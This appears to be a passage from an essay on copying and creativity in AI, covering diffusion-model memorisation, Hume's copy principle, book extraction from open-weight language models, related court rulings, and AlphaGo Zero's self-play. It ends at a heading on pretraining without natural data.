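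Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, found that the same model copies training pictures that have few others near them and makes new ones where the training pictures lie close together. This seems to conflict with the finding by Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues that models copy typical faces first, although they measured the order in which copies appear during training, which is not quite the same thing. Pham found that when the training set is about the size at which copying gives way to generalisation, models also make pictures that match nothing in the training set but recur in nearly the same form. Pham compares them to the false patterns in simple memory networks, which can be blends of two stored patterns.

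### Hume's copy principle

David Hume proposed a similar theory of the human mind. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he divided the contents of the mind into impressions, or sensations and feelings, and ideas, the fainter images of them that we use in thinking. Some ideas, such as the idea of a particular shade of red, are simple, meaning that they cannot be divided. Hume's copy principle holds that every simple idea first comes from a simple impression that it resembles. This is copying in the sense used here, since the impression both resembles the idea and explains it. As evidence, Hume pointed out that people blind from birth have no idea of colour, and that nobody can form an exact idea of the taste of a pineapple without having tasted one.

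In *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume reduced the mind's creative power to compounding, transposing, augmenting and diminishing what experience supplies. Someone who has seen gold and mountains, for example, can imagine a golden mountain. Kamb and Ganguli's formula compounds patches and, because of equivariance, transposes them. The computer scientist Benjamin Hoover told Quanta Magazine that people also assemble things from what they have experienced.

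Hume thought that imagination could do more than copy. He wrote that he could imagine a city such as the New Jerusalem, with golden pavements and walls of rubies, though he had never seen one. The parts of this idea are copies, but the whole is not, because no such city existed for it to resemble. Similarly, a mosaic can be new as a whole even if all its patches come from training pictures.

The comparison is imperfect because a patch is not simple in Hume's sense. Even nine pixels have an arrangement, and the neighbourhoods used early in the process can cover much of a face. A model that reproduces an arrangement that large has copied something complex that someone else may have composed.

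Hume also admitted an exception to his principle. A man has seen every shade of blue except one, and someone lays out all the others from darkest to lightest. Hume thought the man would notice the gap and could imagine the missing shade. He would have a simple idea without having had the matching impression. Hume considered the case too unusual to change his principle. His reason is hard to accept, because the same could happen with musical pitches or any other quality that varies by degrees.

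Kamb and Ganguli's formula could not produce the missing shade. If the process settles, every finished pixel has the exact value of some training pixel, so a colour absent from the training set cannot appear. Levine and Weiss prove that a linear diffusion model draws its pictures from a bell-shaped distribution with the same average and covariance as the training data, and such a distribution normally includes the shades in between. Programs that fit a smooth rule can therefore normally produce the missing shade, which Hume treated as an exception. Whether the new shade counts as recombination depends on what one takes the parts to be. As a pixel value, it is the average of its neighbours and could be called a blend of them. Hume, however, regarded each shade as simple, so for him it could not be made up of two others.

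### The collage objection

Artists who sued the developer Stability AI in 2023 described its image generator as a collage tool. Kamb and Ganguli's theorem may appear to prove them right, since it traces every pixel of a new picture to a training patch. On this view, recombination is copying on a smaller scale, because someone who cuts up a thousand paintings has still taken all the material from the painters.

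The objection is weaker when the pieces are small. Nine pixels that show the edge of a sleeve match patches in a very large number of photographs, so even if a program takes them from one photograph, it copies nothing particular to that photograph. In actual networks, the pieces do not have definite edges. Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, predicted networks' outputs better when they replaced sharply cut patches with weights that could vary gradually from pixel to pixel. A large piece is different because it can contain a recognisable face or a signature.

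If a generated picture were a collage in the ordinary sense, removing the source of an important piece from the training data should change it. Dai and Gifford (2026) tested this in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, using training sets of 256 to 162,770 pictures. They built each model from many components trained on different parts of the data, so they could remove a picture or an artist by switching off every component trained on that data. They then generated again from the same noise and measured the largest change that any single removal caused. This change was smaller for larger training sets, whether they removed one picture, all pictures of one person or all works by one artist. They found the same decline in a smaller check for which they retrained 1,280 models from scratch.

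The objection is stronger when the model is trained on little data. When Dai and Gifford trained a model on 1,336 artworks, one output most resembled a fifteenth-century painting that may be by Robert Campin, and removing Campin's works from the training set changed that output considerably. In a test with black-and-white digits, only 14 of 3,731 outputs stayed exactly the same whichever training item they removed. They also removed only one artist at a time, so their results can't be used to rebut a claim by all the artists together.

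Writers also work with material that others made. A novelist seldom invents a word, and other people have already written most of the word pairs in a novel. Nobody calls this copying, because a single word contains almost nothing specific to one author. A distinctive phrase may contain something of its author, and a whole paragraph certainly does. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 10⁴³ sequences of ten words. Grammar restricts how words can be joined, roughly as the need for matching seams restricts how pieces of pictures can be joined, but common words still leave plenty of room for new sentences. The same standard is reasonable for pictures: recombining pieces is copying only when they are large or distinctive enough to contain what their maker contributed.

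The model compares less well with writers at arrangement. A novelist can choose a word because of something that happened a hundred pages earlier, and someone making a collage can place each piece to suit the whole. In the last steps of Kamb and Ganguli's formula, a pixel has to fit only its immediate neighbours, as if a writer chose each word by looking at the two before it, and this produces the trousers with three legs. The collage objection therefore overstates what a purely local model can do, because a collage normally has an overall composition. Attention supplies some of the missing coordination across the image, but it is the part that the present theory explains least well.

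## Language models that can reproduce whole books

Unlike nine pixels or a common word, a novel contains much that is specific to its maker, and at least one language model can reproduce a novel almost word for word. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. The researchers drew 100 of the 200 at random and chose the rest by hand, including popular novels and books by authors who were suing Meta. The results fit neither side's usual description in such lawsuits, where authors tend to describe language models as giant copying machines and companies reply that the weights hold only statistical correlations.

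### How to compute the probability of a passage

Cooper and colleagues took passages of 100 tokens and split each one in half. The first 50 tokens served as the prompt and the other 50 as the target. They then computed the probability that the model would continue the prompt with exactly the target:

*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

Here *p*₁ is the probability of the first target token given the prompt, *p*₂ is the probability of the second given the prompt and the first target token, and so on. Running the whole passage through the model once gives all 50 probabilities, so no repeated sampling is needed.

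The product shrinks quickly. If every token has a probability of 50%, the target's probability is about one in a quadrillion. Even at 90% per token, it is only about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a target as extracted if *p* was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. At that threshold, entering the same prompt a thousand times would produce the exact target about once.

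To cover a whole book, the calculation is repeated every ten characters, which gives about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that lie in at least one extracted target.

When a model assigns a high probability to a passage from a book, that is good evidence that the text was in its training data, though not necessarily that it came from Books3. To check whether a good model could simply guess how the prompts continue, the researchers used books published in 2025, after Meta had finished collecting data for the Llama models they tested. From one of these novels, they extracted only the copyright notice and popular quotations, even with prompts of 800 tokens. No other passage came within a factor of a trillion of the threshold. They also tested Phi 4, a model whose developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books. From a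 book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, they extracted only famous quotations that the book contains, such as verses from the King James Bible.

### Which books the models reproduced

The table gives the coverage of two books for three models, all of which had Books3 in their training data. The number after each model's name is how many billions of weights it has. Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, was one of the authors suing Meta.

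| Book | Model | Targets with *p* of at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| *Sandman Slim* | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
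| *Sandman Slim* | Llama 1 65B | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| *Sandman Slim* | Pythia 12B | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

At the usual threshold of 0.1%, Llama 3.1 70B covered about 96% of *Harry Potter*. It had also memorised nearly all of Orwell's *1984*. But the researchers could extract from it only about 0.6% of the passages they drew at random from Books3, and its coverage of most of the 200 books was below 2%. A company that reports only the average can truthfully call memorisation rare even if its model has memorised a few novels almost completely.

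Many books fall in between. Llama 3.1 70B covered about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size from other companies, DeepSeek and Qwen, covered 4% and 6%. Newer versions of Llama also usually retained more of a given book than older ones of similar size. How much a model memorises therefore depends partly on its developer's training choices.

The figures also depend on the length of the prompt. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage by Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Low coverage in this study is therefore weak evidence that a model has not memorised a book. However, some passages stayed below the threshold at every prompt length.

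The method needs half of a book's text to recover the other half, so high coverage does not by itself mean that anyone could extract the whole book. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried a harder test with *Harry Potter*. They gave Llama 3.1 70B only "Mr. and Mrs. D", the start of the first sentence, and used a search procedure that looks for the most probable continuation. The model then continued its own output, and the researchers added only the chapter headings, because it tended to stop at the end of a chapter. This produced a near-exact copy of all 304 pages, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Most of the differences were in formatting. The researchers stress that this was an extreme case and that most of the other books they tested were very different.

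The output is a copy by the definition used here, because it resembles the novel and the only credible explanation is that the novel was in the training data. Llama can also write sentences that appear in no book, so the same training procedure and weights can produce both copies and new text.

### How much a model can store

A model can reproduce a whole book only if its weights have room for the text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) measured how much models can store by training small language models on random sequences of tokens. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them.

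Suppose one of the sequences is a record of 100 coin tosses, which takes 100 bits to write down. After training, the model gives this sequence a probability of one in 2²⁰. Anyone who has the model can write the sequence down in 20 bits, so the model must hold the other 80. Morris and colleagues added up these differences over all the training sequences. The total rose with the size of the training set until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with twice the numerical precision raised this limit only slightly, from 3.5 to 3.8 bits.

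Memorisation is harder to measure in ordinary text because a model can predict much of it without having memorised it. A model that can do arithmetic may answer "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" correctly even if the question was never in its training data. Morris and colleagues therefore counted as memorised only what a model could predict better than a larger model trained on much more data. They found that models memorised individual texts until they ran out of capacity. With more data, the models memorised less of the individual texts and began to generalise, much as image generators copy less when they have larger training sets.

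Other estimates are lower, partly because they measure the storage of different kinds of information. According to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), models trained on invented biographies stored about 2 bits per weight if each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, but 1 bit if it appeared 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per weight for examples with random labels.

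Even the highest of these figures implies that a large model cannot retain most of its training data. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can hold 3.6 gigabytes, about one two-thousandth of that text. But a model can still have room for many particular books. One with 70 billion weights could hold about 31 gigabytes, enough for more than 100,000 novels the length of *The Great Gatsby* as uncompressed text, though this would leave no room for anything else. This estimate assumes that the 3.6-bit figure also applies to a model some ten thousand times larger than those on which Morris and colleagues measured it. Still, it shows that a model's limited size is an argument only against the claim that it contains everything it was trained on.

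### Why some learning requires memorisation

If memorisation were merely a defect, developers could remove it without making their models worse. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proved that for some kinds of data this is impossible. The proof concerns programs that learn to label things, for example to name the bird in a photograph. Feldman defines how far a program has memorised the label of training example *i* by leaving that example out:

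mem(*i*) = Pr(correct label for *i* after training on all examples) − Pr(correct label for *i* after training on all examples except *i*)

These are probabilities because training usually involves some randomness. A score near 1 means the program gets the label right only because that example was in its training data. The program that fitted a straight line to three number pairs scores 0 on each pair, and the one that fitted a parabola scores close to 1. The score can miss memorisation when the data contain duplicates, as with the poem on a thousand websites.

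Feldman's argument depends on rare cases. Collections of pictures and texts usually have a long tail, meaning that a few kinds of case are common and many are rare. In a collection of bird pictures, one kind might be a species seen from a particular angle or against a particular background.

Suppose a program learns to name birds from 100 labelled photographs. Four common kinds each make up 10% of bird photographs in general, fifty rare kinds make up 1% each, and a thousand very rare kinds make up 0.01% each. Suppose also that the other birds give no clue to the name of a rare one. Each rare kind has a 37% chance of appearing exactly once among the 100 photographs, so about 18 of the 50 will do so, as will about 10 of the thousand very rare kinds.

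If the program does not memorise the names of birds it was shown only once, it will misname the 18 rare kinds in future, and they make up about 18% of all bird photographs. Not memorising the 10 very rare kinds would make it misname only another 0.1%. But it was shown each of the 28 kinds once, so it cannot separate the two groups and has to memorise all 28 to name the 18 correctly.

Feldman's theorem turns this into a general inequality. In the simplest case it reads:

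error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (number of examples seen once that the program mislabels)

The factor τ₁ is the expected frequency of a kind that appeared exactly once. In the bird example it is (18 × 1% + 10 × 0.01%) / 28, or about 0.65%, and multiplying this by 28 gives the loss of about 18%. Feldman's example has 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, and the frequency of each kind is inversely proportional to its rank. About 17% of the training examples are the only one of their kind. A program that does not fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the lowest possible error, which is about 15% if there are ten labels.

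### Why Feldman's theorem does not make all learning copying

The theorem assumes that the learner does not know in advance which kinds are common. The loss is large only if kinds that one would expect to see about once make up a substantial share of all cases. The inequality shows only that a good learner must get its training examples right. The learner needs to memorise an example's label only if it cannot work the label out from the other examples. An extension to real photographs, no two of which are the same, also assumes that getting one example right helps with others of its kind.

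Some evidence suggests that real data are like this. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found that removing memorised examples from standard image collections made the resulting models noticeably less accurate. They also found pairs of unusual pictures in which the model had memorised one and often failed on the other when trained without the first. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports supporting results for both pictures and language, but describes it as unclear how far such theoretical settings apply to typical datasets.

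Even where the assumptions hold, the program needs to retain only a label, not the work itself. Picking one of the 1,054 kinds of bird takes about ten bits, far too few to reproduce a photograph. Similarly, a person learning English has to memorise that the past tense of "go" is "went", because they couldn't guess it from other verbs, but nobody would call the word a copy of the sentence where they first met it. Later theorems, however, describe data for which a good learner must retain almost everything about some examples. Haviv and colleagues reply that only someone who already knows the distribution of the data could recover those examples.

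The theorem also leaves room for learning without memorisation. In the bird example, a program that forgot every bird it had seen only once would still name more than half of new birds correctly, because it would recognise the common kinds and the rare ones it had seen several times. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare cases can also help a model handle combinations of features it has not seen together.

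Feldman's argument does not fit *Harry Potter* well. It concerns cases that occur once in the training data, while the books that Llama reproduced most fully were often popular ones, whose text probably occurred many times. A model does need to memorise a famous quotation to reproduce it on request. But nothing in the theorem suggests that a model must be able to recite 304 pages of a novel to write good fiction of the same kind, so a developer cannot use the theorem to show that this memorisation was unavoidable.

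### Two courts on whether weights are a copy

Within one week in November 2025, courts in London and Munich gave opposite answers on whether a model was a copy of works in its training data.

In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), England's High Court of Justice rejected Getty's claim that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" of its photographs. Getty had dropped its claim about training because there was no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. Getty argued instead that downloading the weights brought an infringing copy into the country. Under British law, an imported article can be an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright, and making these weights had involved copying Getty's photographs onto computers. Getty expressly did not claim that the weights contained any of the photographs.

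The judge, Joanna Smith, agreed with Getty that an infringing copy need not be a physical object, but held that it must have contained a copy at some point. A memory chip is an infringing copy while it holds pirated data, even for a fraction of a second. The weights of Stable Diffusion had never contained a copy of Getty's photographs, so she concluded that they were not an infringing copy, although training had used copies of the photographs.

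In the Munich case, GEMA, which manages the rights of German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright* (2025) identifies the models as GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GEMA argued that the chatbot had output large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple requests. The court compared the lyrics in the training data with the chatbot's answers and, as PwC's *LG München* reports, ruled out chance because the lyrics were too long and complex. It concluded that the weights embodied the lyrics and that this was a reproduction in the legal sense. It granted an injunction and damages, though Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) notes that it dismissed a further claim over the false attribution of altered lyrics.

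The Munich court inferred copying from access and close resemblance, as courts do with human copyists. The London court could not make the same inference because there was no evidence that Stable Diffusion had memorised any of Getty's photographs.

The two rulings are therefore easier to reconcile than their results suggest. The court in Getty considered whether weights can be an infringing copy without containing the work, while the court in GEMA considered whether the weights in that case did contain it. Joanna Smith's reasoning leaves open the possibility that a model that had memorised a photograph would be an infringing copy of it.

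Some of her wording goes further, however, and says that Stable Diffusion does not store its training data. She accepted an expert's comparison between its weights, which take up 3.44 gigabytes, and a training collection of about 220 terabytes. The difference in size proves only that the weights cannot contain all the pictures. They could still contain some, just as any large model could easily contain nine song lyrics, and the experts in the case agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce nearly identical copies of training images.

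In a further judgment, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), Joanna Smith gave Getty permission to appeal because reasonable lawyers could disagree about what "infringing copy" means. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* previews the Court of Appeal hearing, which was due in the week of 9 November 2026. Getty argues that a model can be an infringing copy even if its weights contain no photographs, so a victory would not establish that they contain any. The Munich judgment was also not final when the court gave it, and the European Audiovisual Observatory considered an appeal by OpenAI very likely. In July 2026 the same court ruled against the music generator Suno on similar grounds, according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*.

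### Is a work in the weights if it is hard to get out?

American courts have yet to decide whether a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect them to adopt a functional test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. By this test, Llama 3.1 70B would probably contain a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*. Lemley and Cooper call this result unsatisfying and suggest changes to the law. Lemley has represented defendants in several of the lawsuits, including those against Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic.

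If a model's weights contain a copy of a book, they could infringe copyright even if no user ever asks for the book, and each download would make another copy. Cooper and colleagues assume, conservatively, that people have downloaded Llama 3.1 70B a million times. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work and lets courts order the destruction of infringing copies. A model might still qualify as fair use, however.

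Haviv and colleagues propose separating memorisation from copyright and looking for infringement in the output. They point out that an encrypted file holds exactly as much information as the original but arguably isn't a copy if nobody has the key. A deleted file that an expert could still reconstruct from a hard drive is a similar case. They also cite legal scholars who hold that copying inside a machine does not use a work as expression, because nobody reads the work there.

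The encryption example is convincing for works that nobody can recover, and the functional test gives the same result for them. But the example counts against Haviv and colleagues for *Harry Potter*, where the "key" was the first few words of the book and some ordinary software. They also object that Cooper and colleagues extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* with prompts taken from the same book. Tests on books published after training largely refute this objection, because prompts from those books did not produce the text that followed. The argument about expression is harder to rebut, since it starts from the premise that the text is in the weights and concludes only that this doesn't matter to copyright, but it does not show that the model learned from the novel without copying it.

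The functional test also has a problem, because how easily a text can be extracted depends on the method as well as the weights. Cooper and colleagues note that a passage with a probability of 0.1%, which would take about a thousand attempts by random sampling, can often be recovered almost word for word in a single attempt with a better search procedure. Under the functional test, a model could become a copy of a book years after its release, with its weights unchanged, because someone had published a better method. This may be acceptable in a rule about who should pay damages, but it is odd as an account of what the model contains. For that purpose, it seems better to say that the text was there all along but had been hard to extract.

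A court will have to apply whichever test it adopts to one work at a time. Llama 3.1 70B copied *Harry Potter* but, as far as anyone has shown, retained almost nothing of *Sandman Slim*, although both were in its training data. How much a model retains can differ greatly even between two books by the same author. Cooper and colleagues conclude that class actions, in which a few authors sue on behalf of all, are badly suited to claims about memorisation.

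## Go programs trained without human games

In 2017, Google DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a Go program whose training data contained nothing that people had made. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid and try to surround territory. AlphaGo Zero generated all its training examples by playing against itself, which is called self-play. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, had started from human games, so comparing the two programs shows what a learner gains from other people's examples and what it can work out from the consequences of its own moves.

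### AlphaGo began by imitating people

No computer can search Go exhaustively, because the tree of possible games has roughly 10³⁶⁰ positions (Dean, 2026, *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*). A program therefore has to choose which moves to examine, and AlphaGo first learned to do this from human games. According to Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, DeepMind trained a network on 28.4 million positions from 160,000 games by strong players until it could predict the human move 56% of the time.

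A network trained only by imitation won just 11% of its games against Pachi, an older program. DeepMind then had the network play earlier versions of itself, and adjusted its weights to make its moves more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. After more than a million games, it beat Pachi 85% of the time. A second network learned from self-play to predict the winner from a position. During a match, AlphaGo used both kinds of network to guide a search through possible continuations. In March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

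### How AlphaGo Zero learned from its own games

AlphaGo Zero has a single network, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. For any position, the network returns a probability for each move and a value from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Its weights start at random, so these numbers are meaningless at first.

Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a sequence of moves from the current position until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined, and the network then evaluates that position. At every step along the way, the simulation takes the move with the highest score:

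score = *Q* + *c* · *P* · √*N* / (1 + *n*)

*Q* is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through this move. *P* is the probability the network gave the move, *n* is the number of times the search has tried it, and *N* is the total number of times the search has tried any move from that position. The constant *c* sets how widely the search explores.

Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has run 100 simulations. The network gave move A a probability of 60%, and after 80 tries its average value is 0.1. Its score is 0.1 + 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.17. The network gave move B only 10%, but after four tries its average value is 0.2, so its score is 0.2 + 0.1 × 10/5 = 0.4. The next simulation will try B. If B continues to do well, the search may correct the network's initial estimate by giving B 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations. During the first 30 moves of a game, the program would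 then play B with a probability of 75%. After that, it always plays the move that the search tried most often.

When the game is over, the program determines the winner from the rules. Training then changes the weights to reduce this error:

error = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π · log *p* + a small penalty on large weights

Here *v* is the value the network gave a position, and *z* is 1 if the player to move won the game and −1 if that player lost. The sum is over all moves, where π is the share of simulations each move received and *p* is the probability the network gave it. In the example, training raises the network's probability for B from 10% towards 75%. The improved network then guides the next search, which finds even better moves. A new version of the network takes over generating games only if it wins more than 55% of 400 games against the best version so far.

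The second term is the same kind of error that language models minimise, so AlphaGo Zero also learns by imitation, but it imitates the results of its own search. A network that imitated only its own first guesses would learn nothing. The new information comes from the search, which looks further ahead than the network does, and from the result of each game. Even games between players who move at random have a winner, which is enough for learning to start.

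### What the matches show about human data

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero for about three days, during which it played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0.

This score is weaker evidence about the effect of human data than it seems, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. When Silver and colleagues tested the design separately, two changes each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength. A 200-point lead means winning 75% of games, or odds of three to one. A 1,200-point lead therefore means odds of about 700 to one, so the design alone could produce a score near 100 to 0.

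Silver and colleagues made a better comparison by training a network of AlphaGo Zero's design on human games. Its most probable move matched the professional's in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero. Yet after less than 24 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the player that used the human-trained network. A network that imitates people also learns their mistakes, and predicting a mistake correctly does not help it win. According to the paper's text, the human-trained network was also better at predicting who won professional games, but in the paper's table that network has the larger error, 0.207 against 0.177.

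These results show that a Go program doesn't need human games, but not that starting with them does harm. AlphaGo Master, which started with human games but otherwise used much the same method, beat top professionals 60–0 online. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master by 89 games to 11, though its size and long training may explain part of the margin.

### Openings that the program rediscovered

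Go players study joseki, sequences of moves in a corner that they consider balanced for both sides. During its three days of training, AlphaGo Zero played five joseki that are common among professionals, including the small avalanche. After 47 hours, the corner sequence it played most often was the 3-3 invasion, which is also common in professional play. This frequency is more telling than a single appearance, which could be a coincidence among millions of games. AlphaGo Zero later dropped this version for a new variation, and Silver and colleagues report that it came to prefer variants that nobody had known before.

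AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a different order from people. After three hours of training, it focused on capturing stones, much as a human beginner does. But it learned ladders, long capturing sequences that are among the first things people learn, only much later.

The court in *Sheldon* imagined a second author writing Keats's ode without knowing the original, and the rediscovered joseki are a real example of this kind. The program's sequences match those of professionals, but it had no access to professional games, so these cannot explain the match. Both sets of sequences follow from the rules of Go, much as two photographs may look alike because they show the same bridge. In Boden's terms, the rediscoveries are at most personally creative, like the girl's comparison of sleep to knitting, and nobody had given the program the key ideas. The new variations could also count as historically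 creative.

### Move 37

AlphaGo's most famous move was the 37th of its second game against Lee Sedol, a stone on the fifth line from the edge. A Go proverb recommended the third line for territory and the fourth for influence. Commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, and Lee Sedol took more than 12 minutes to reply. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo, according to Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026).

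DeepMind's engineers found that the program had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move. As Dean explains, this figure came from the network that imitated people, so it does not measure how likely AlphaGo was to play there. People can still find moves with odds this low. Lee Sedol turned the fourth game in his favour with move 78, for which Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* gives the same odds. The figure also applies to only one particular move. If 200 legal moves each had a probability of 1 in 10,000, a person would play one of them about once every 50 turns.

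The low probability is better evidence that AlphaGo did not copy the move. In the search formula, a small *P* counts against a move. The blogger katbailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that move 37 must therefore have had a very high *Q*. AlphaGo calculated *Q* partly with the network it had trained on self-play and partly by quickly playing games out to the end. A simpler network trained on human moves chose the moves in these quick games, so human play had some influence on the evaluation, but AlphaGo chose move 37 despite having learned that people were unlikely to play it.

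Lee Sedol said that move 37 convinced him AlphaGo was creative. Boden (2009) holds in *Computer Models of Creativity* that AI can model all three of her kinds of creativity, not only recombination. Which kind AlphaGo showed depends on which rules one has in mind. Move 37 obeyed the rules of Go, which makes it exploratory. Halina nevertheless argues that AlphaGo achieved transformational creativity, because Boden defines a conceptual space as a disciplined way of thinking that a social group knows and values, and professional Go theory fits that definition. AlphaGo departed from that theory when it regularly left joseki unfinished to play elsewhere, and when it crawled along the second line, which a proverb calls "the route to defeat". Hassabis sets a higher standard, under which true invention would mean inventing a game as deep as Go.

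Halina is right that the programs transformed Go theory, but the change was in the thinking of human players, whom the convention had restricted. "Exploratory" better describes what the programs themselves did. Schoenberg knew the rule about the home key and dropped it, whereas AlphaGo Zero had never learned the proverb about the second line and so could not drop it. AlphaGo is somewhat closer to Schoenberg, since imitation had given it human habits, but those habits made some moves less probable without ruling them out.

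### Whether search can amount to insight

In a forum discussion, *what was so great about move 37*, someone asks whether AlphaGo's extensive search makes the move a less impressive example of creativity. Halina's account implies that search can count in the program's favour. She compares AlphaGo with animals that seem to solve problems by insight. Some ravens, for example, get food hanging from a long string on the first trial by pulling up a length, holding it under one foot and pulling again. Psychologists who credit them with insight usually mention that the birds can run through the actions in their heads before trying them and can apply general knowledge of objects to unfamiliar problems.

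Halina thinks AlphaGo has something like the first ability, because it tests moves in simulated games before choosing one, including moves that its training did not recommend. It lacks the second. In Tibetan Go, a player who holds all four corner points gets extra points. Human players can usually adapt to such a change, but AlphaGo cannot, because everything it learned concerns the standard game. Halina concludes that AlphaGo is creative, but by a process unlike animal insight.

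One objection is that insight is supposed to occur without trial and error, while AlphaGo trained by trial and error on an enormous scale. Halina can reply that imagining a solution amounts to running trials in a simulation, but this applies only to AlphaGo's search, not its training. Psychologists testing for insight try to rule out earlier practice. They became more doubtful that Betty, a crow that bent a wire into a hook, had shown insight when they learned that her species makes hooked tools in the wild. By this standard, AlphaGo's millions of practice games weaken the case for its insight, although many of the positions in its matches are new to it.

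AlphaGo's simulations also follow exact rules that programmers gave it, whereas a raven has to find out how string behaves. But Dean notes that MuZero, a successor from 2020, learned to plan without being given the rules. A professional who finds a brilliant Go move seems to use little knowledge from outside Go, so one might object that general knowledge is too much to ask for. Halina, however, asks whether the program has the abilities that psychologists look for in animals, and the professional and the program differ in those abilities.

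### What players learned from the programs

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues used a superhuman Go program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. Professionals made better decisions after such programs appeared, and the improvement was associated with more moves that nobody had played before.

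This is an association, and TuesdayBornWhale, a competitive Go player, thinks the same data show only a minimal effect (*Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, 2025). Under this measure, a player who memorises an opening a program often plays will also score well when a similar program rates the moves, even without understanding why they are good. Some of the improvement could therefore be people copying machines.

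Testing players on unfamiliar positions would better distinguish understanding from copying. Chess would suit such a test. AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, taught itself chess as well as Go, and Hassabis says it found interesting new chess strategies even though people had already analysed the game heavily with computers. Researchers could show strong players AlphaZero's moves in some positions, then test them on others that call for the same idea but where memorised moves would not help. They could also have a second group practise without AlphaZero, to measure how much of any improvement came from practice alone.

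In *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*, 장 (2026) reports Lee Sedol's view that Go shows how quickly human ability rises when people study AI. Lee called the gap between himself and today's best player, Shin Jin-seo, the difference between heaven and earth. In July 2026, Shin beat the program KataGo by two games to one, but he had a two-stone handicap in his favour, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

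### What the programmers supplied

AlphaGo Zero shows that a learning program can do more than rearrange what people have made. It trained without human games, yet it arrived at some of the same openings as professionals and at others they had not found.

AlphaGo Zero started with some built-in knowledge, which Silver and colleagues list. It knew the rules exactly and used them to simulate moves and score finished games. Its network had the same grid structure as the board, and it could treat rotated or reflected positions as equivalent. The programmers also gave it the goal of winning and a search procedure that accounted for much of its strength. With search, the larger AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185, but its network alone reached only 3,055, slightly less than the first AlphaGo to beat a professional. Models trained on no natural data help to answer whether a system can learn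 with even less.

Go is also an unusually favourable case, because its rules determine which moves are good. With unlimited time, a computer could work out perfect play from the rules alone. This is why a program can rediscover the 3-3 invasion through self-play, without seeing a human game. Mathematics is similar where a program can check the answers. But no short set of rules determines what a face looks like or what an English word means, so a program could not learn these through self-play alone.

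## A model trained on no natural data

No rules like those of Go determine what a text or a photograph contains. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could still predict them better than chance without training on either. They trained small networks only on the output of computer programs that another network had written, then measured how well these small networks predicted text, pictures, speech and music.

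### Two networks and a very small programming language

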